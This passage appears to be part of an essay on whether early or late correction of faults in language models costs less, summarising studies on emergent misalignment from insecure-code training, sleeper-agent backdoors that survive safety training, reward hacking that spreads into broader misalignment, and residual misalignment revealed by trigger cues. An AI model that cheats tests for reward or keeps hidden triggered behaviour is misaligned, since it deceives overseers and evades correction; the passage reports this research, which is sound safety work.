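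The cost-of-defect curve assumes that an early correction stays in place. Writing more code doesn't undo a corrected requirement, but later training can undo a correction to a model. Developers therefore have to check later examples and rewards against the specification even if the model has already learned it. In this experiment, removing the 164 opposing examples would have been the best repair.

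### Damage from a narrow set of examples

Some faults first arise in post-training. Models trained to write code with security flaws can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced this in GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse it.

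Repairing the misaligned model took only 35 training steps on about 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, 0.1 per cent of its test answers were still misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, but the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated examples seem to suppress the wider misalignment better than they suppress the original fault of writing insecure code.

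This late repair takes remarkably little effort, though Wang and colleagues caution that it doesn't apply to every kind of misalignment. Alignment pretraining wouldn't have been a substitute, since Tice and colleagues found that it didn't protect their models from emergent misalignment.

The repair may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned GPT-4o models up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, far more than Wang and colleagues used. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the instructions asked for answers as a Python string, a cue that had triggered misaligned answers in their experiment with mixed data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41 per cent.

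Checking the data beforehand can be cheap as well. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment in models when as little as 5 per cent of the training data was insecure code. If a reviewer reads 60 examples at random from such a set, the chance of seeing at least one bad example is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

provided that the reviewer can recognise insecure code. Early and late repair cost little here, but only the early one avoids leaving something hidden.

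An older study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), made late repair look much less promising. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this behaviour could survive reinforcement learning, further training on good examples, and training against hostile prompts.

The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues repaired a fault that appeared in answers to ordinary questions, whereas the sleeper agents' fault stayed hidden until the trigger appeared. Training on ordinary conversations is unlikely to change how a model responds to a trigger that is absent from them. The small remainder that Dubiński and colleagues found behaves in much the same way, although nobody planted it.

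### Misalignment that spreads from reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to do this in realistic training and then became misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues summarise the results, which cover one intervention during training and one afterwards.

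Rewording the prompt during training to say that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. The likely reason is that models learn from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, but a model that has permission to cheat can do so without becoming an assistant that breaks rules.

The late repair was ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. It eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained in some tasks where the model acted as an agent. A company that tested only chat would have missed the remaining misalignment.

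The permission in the reworded prompt also seems to work only if the model has it when it acts. When the researchers recorded the model's behaviour first and reworded the prompts in the records before training on them, misalignment still appeared, especially in agentic tasks.

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, so this result is the best evidence that acting before the fault spreads has a large benefit. But rewording doesn't repair the original fault, specification misalignment. Training still rewards cheating, and the prompt now allows it. Developers would also need to fix the tests that the model can cheat.

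The rewording may also leave part of the problem in place but hidden. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the behaviour. When they repeated that instruction after training, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained on its own false answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had been trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the effect in a different model. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't establish how much of the problem remains in Anthropic's setting.

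### What a real cost curve would need

Sorted by kind of fault, the results don't form one curve.

| Kind of fault | How late repair compares with early action |
|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Much worse: further training undoes it, and a lasting repair means pretraining again |
| Expectations about how AIs behave | About as good on simple tests, and cheaper |
| Later examples that conflict with the specification | Necessary, because early training doesn't protect against them |
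| Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning | Cheap and nearly complete, with a small hidden remainder |
| Misalignment spreading from reward hacking | Worse in agentic tasks than rewording the prompt during training |

This ordering is tentative because the experiments differ in much more than timing. The models range from 61 million to 110 billion parameters, and the tests range from two-option questions to long tasks. Some researchers planted a fault, while others looked for one that arose by itself. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give copies of one model the same fault, discover it at successive phases, and repair each copy until it passed the same tests. Those tests should include prompts that resemble the faulty data, or low-effort repairs will look more effective than they are.

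These studies also leave out the hours people spent finding the fault, choosing a remedy and checking the result, though they give some figures for computing. Those hours could easily matter more than the computing when the repair itself takes 35 training steps.

The work needed for late repairs may be falling. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise post-training remedies for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best remedies significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. If agents can do this routinely, late repairs will take less staff time, so early analysis will save less. But the agents worked on failures that people had already noticed and built public benchmarks to measure.

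Repeating the comparison for faults in pretraining would take a lot of compute. At 20,000 chip-hours a run, five runs at each of four starting points would take 400,000 chip-hours, even for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Researchers could start with faults in midtraining or post-training, where a run takes much less compute.

A laboratory experiment would leave out the harm a fault does before anyone finds it, because the experiment's models have no users. In the break-even rule for early analysis, that harm can outweigh every repair cost. Developers could estimate it from real incidents by recording when a fault entered the model, when someone first noticed it, how many people used the model in between, and what happened to them.
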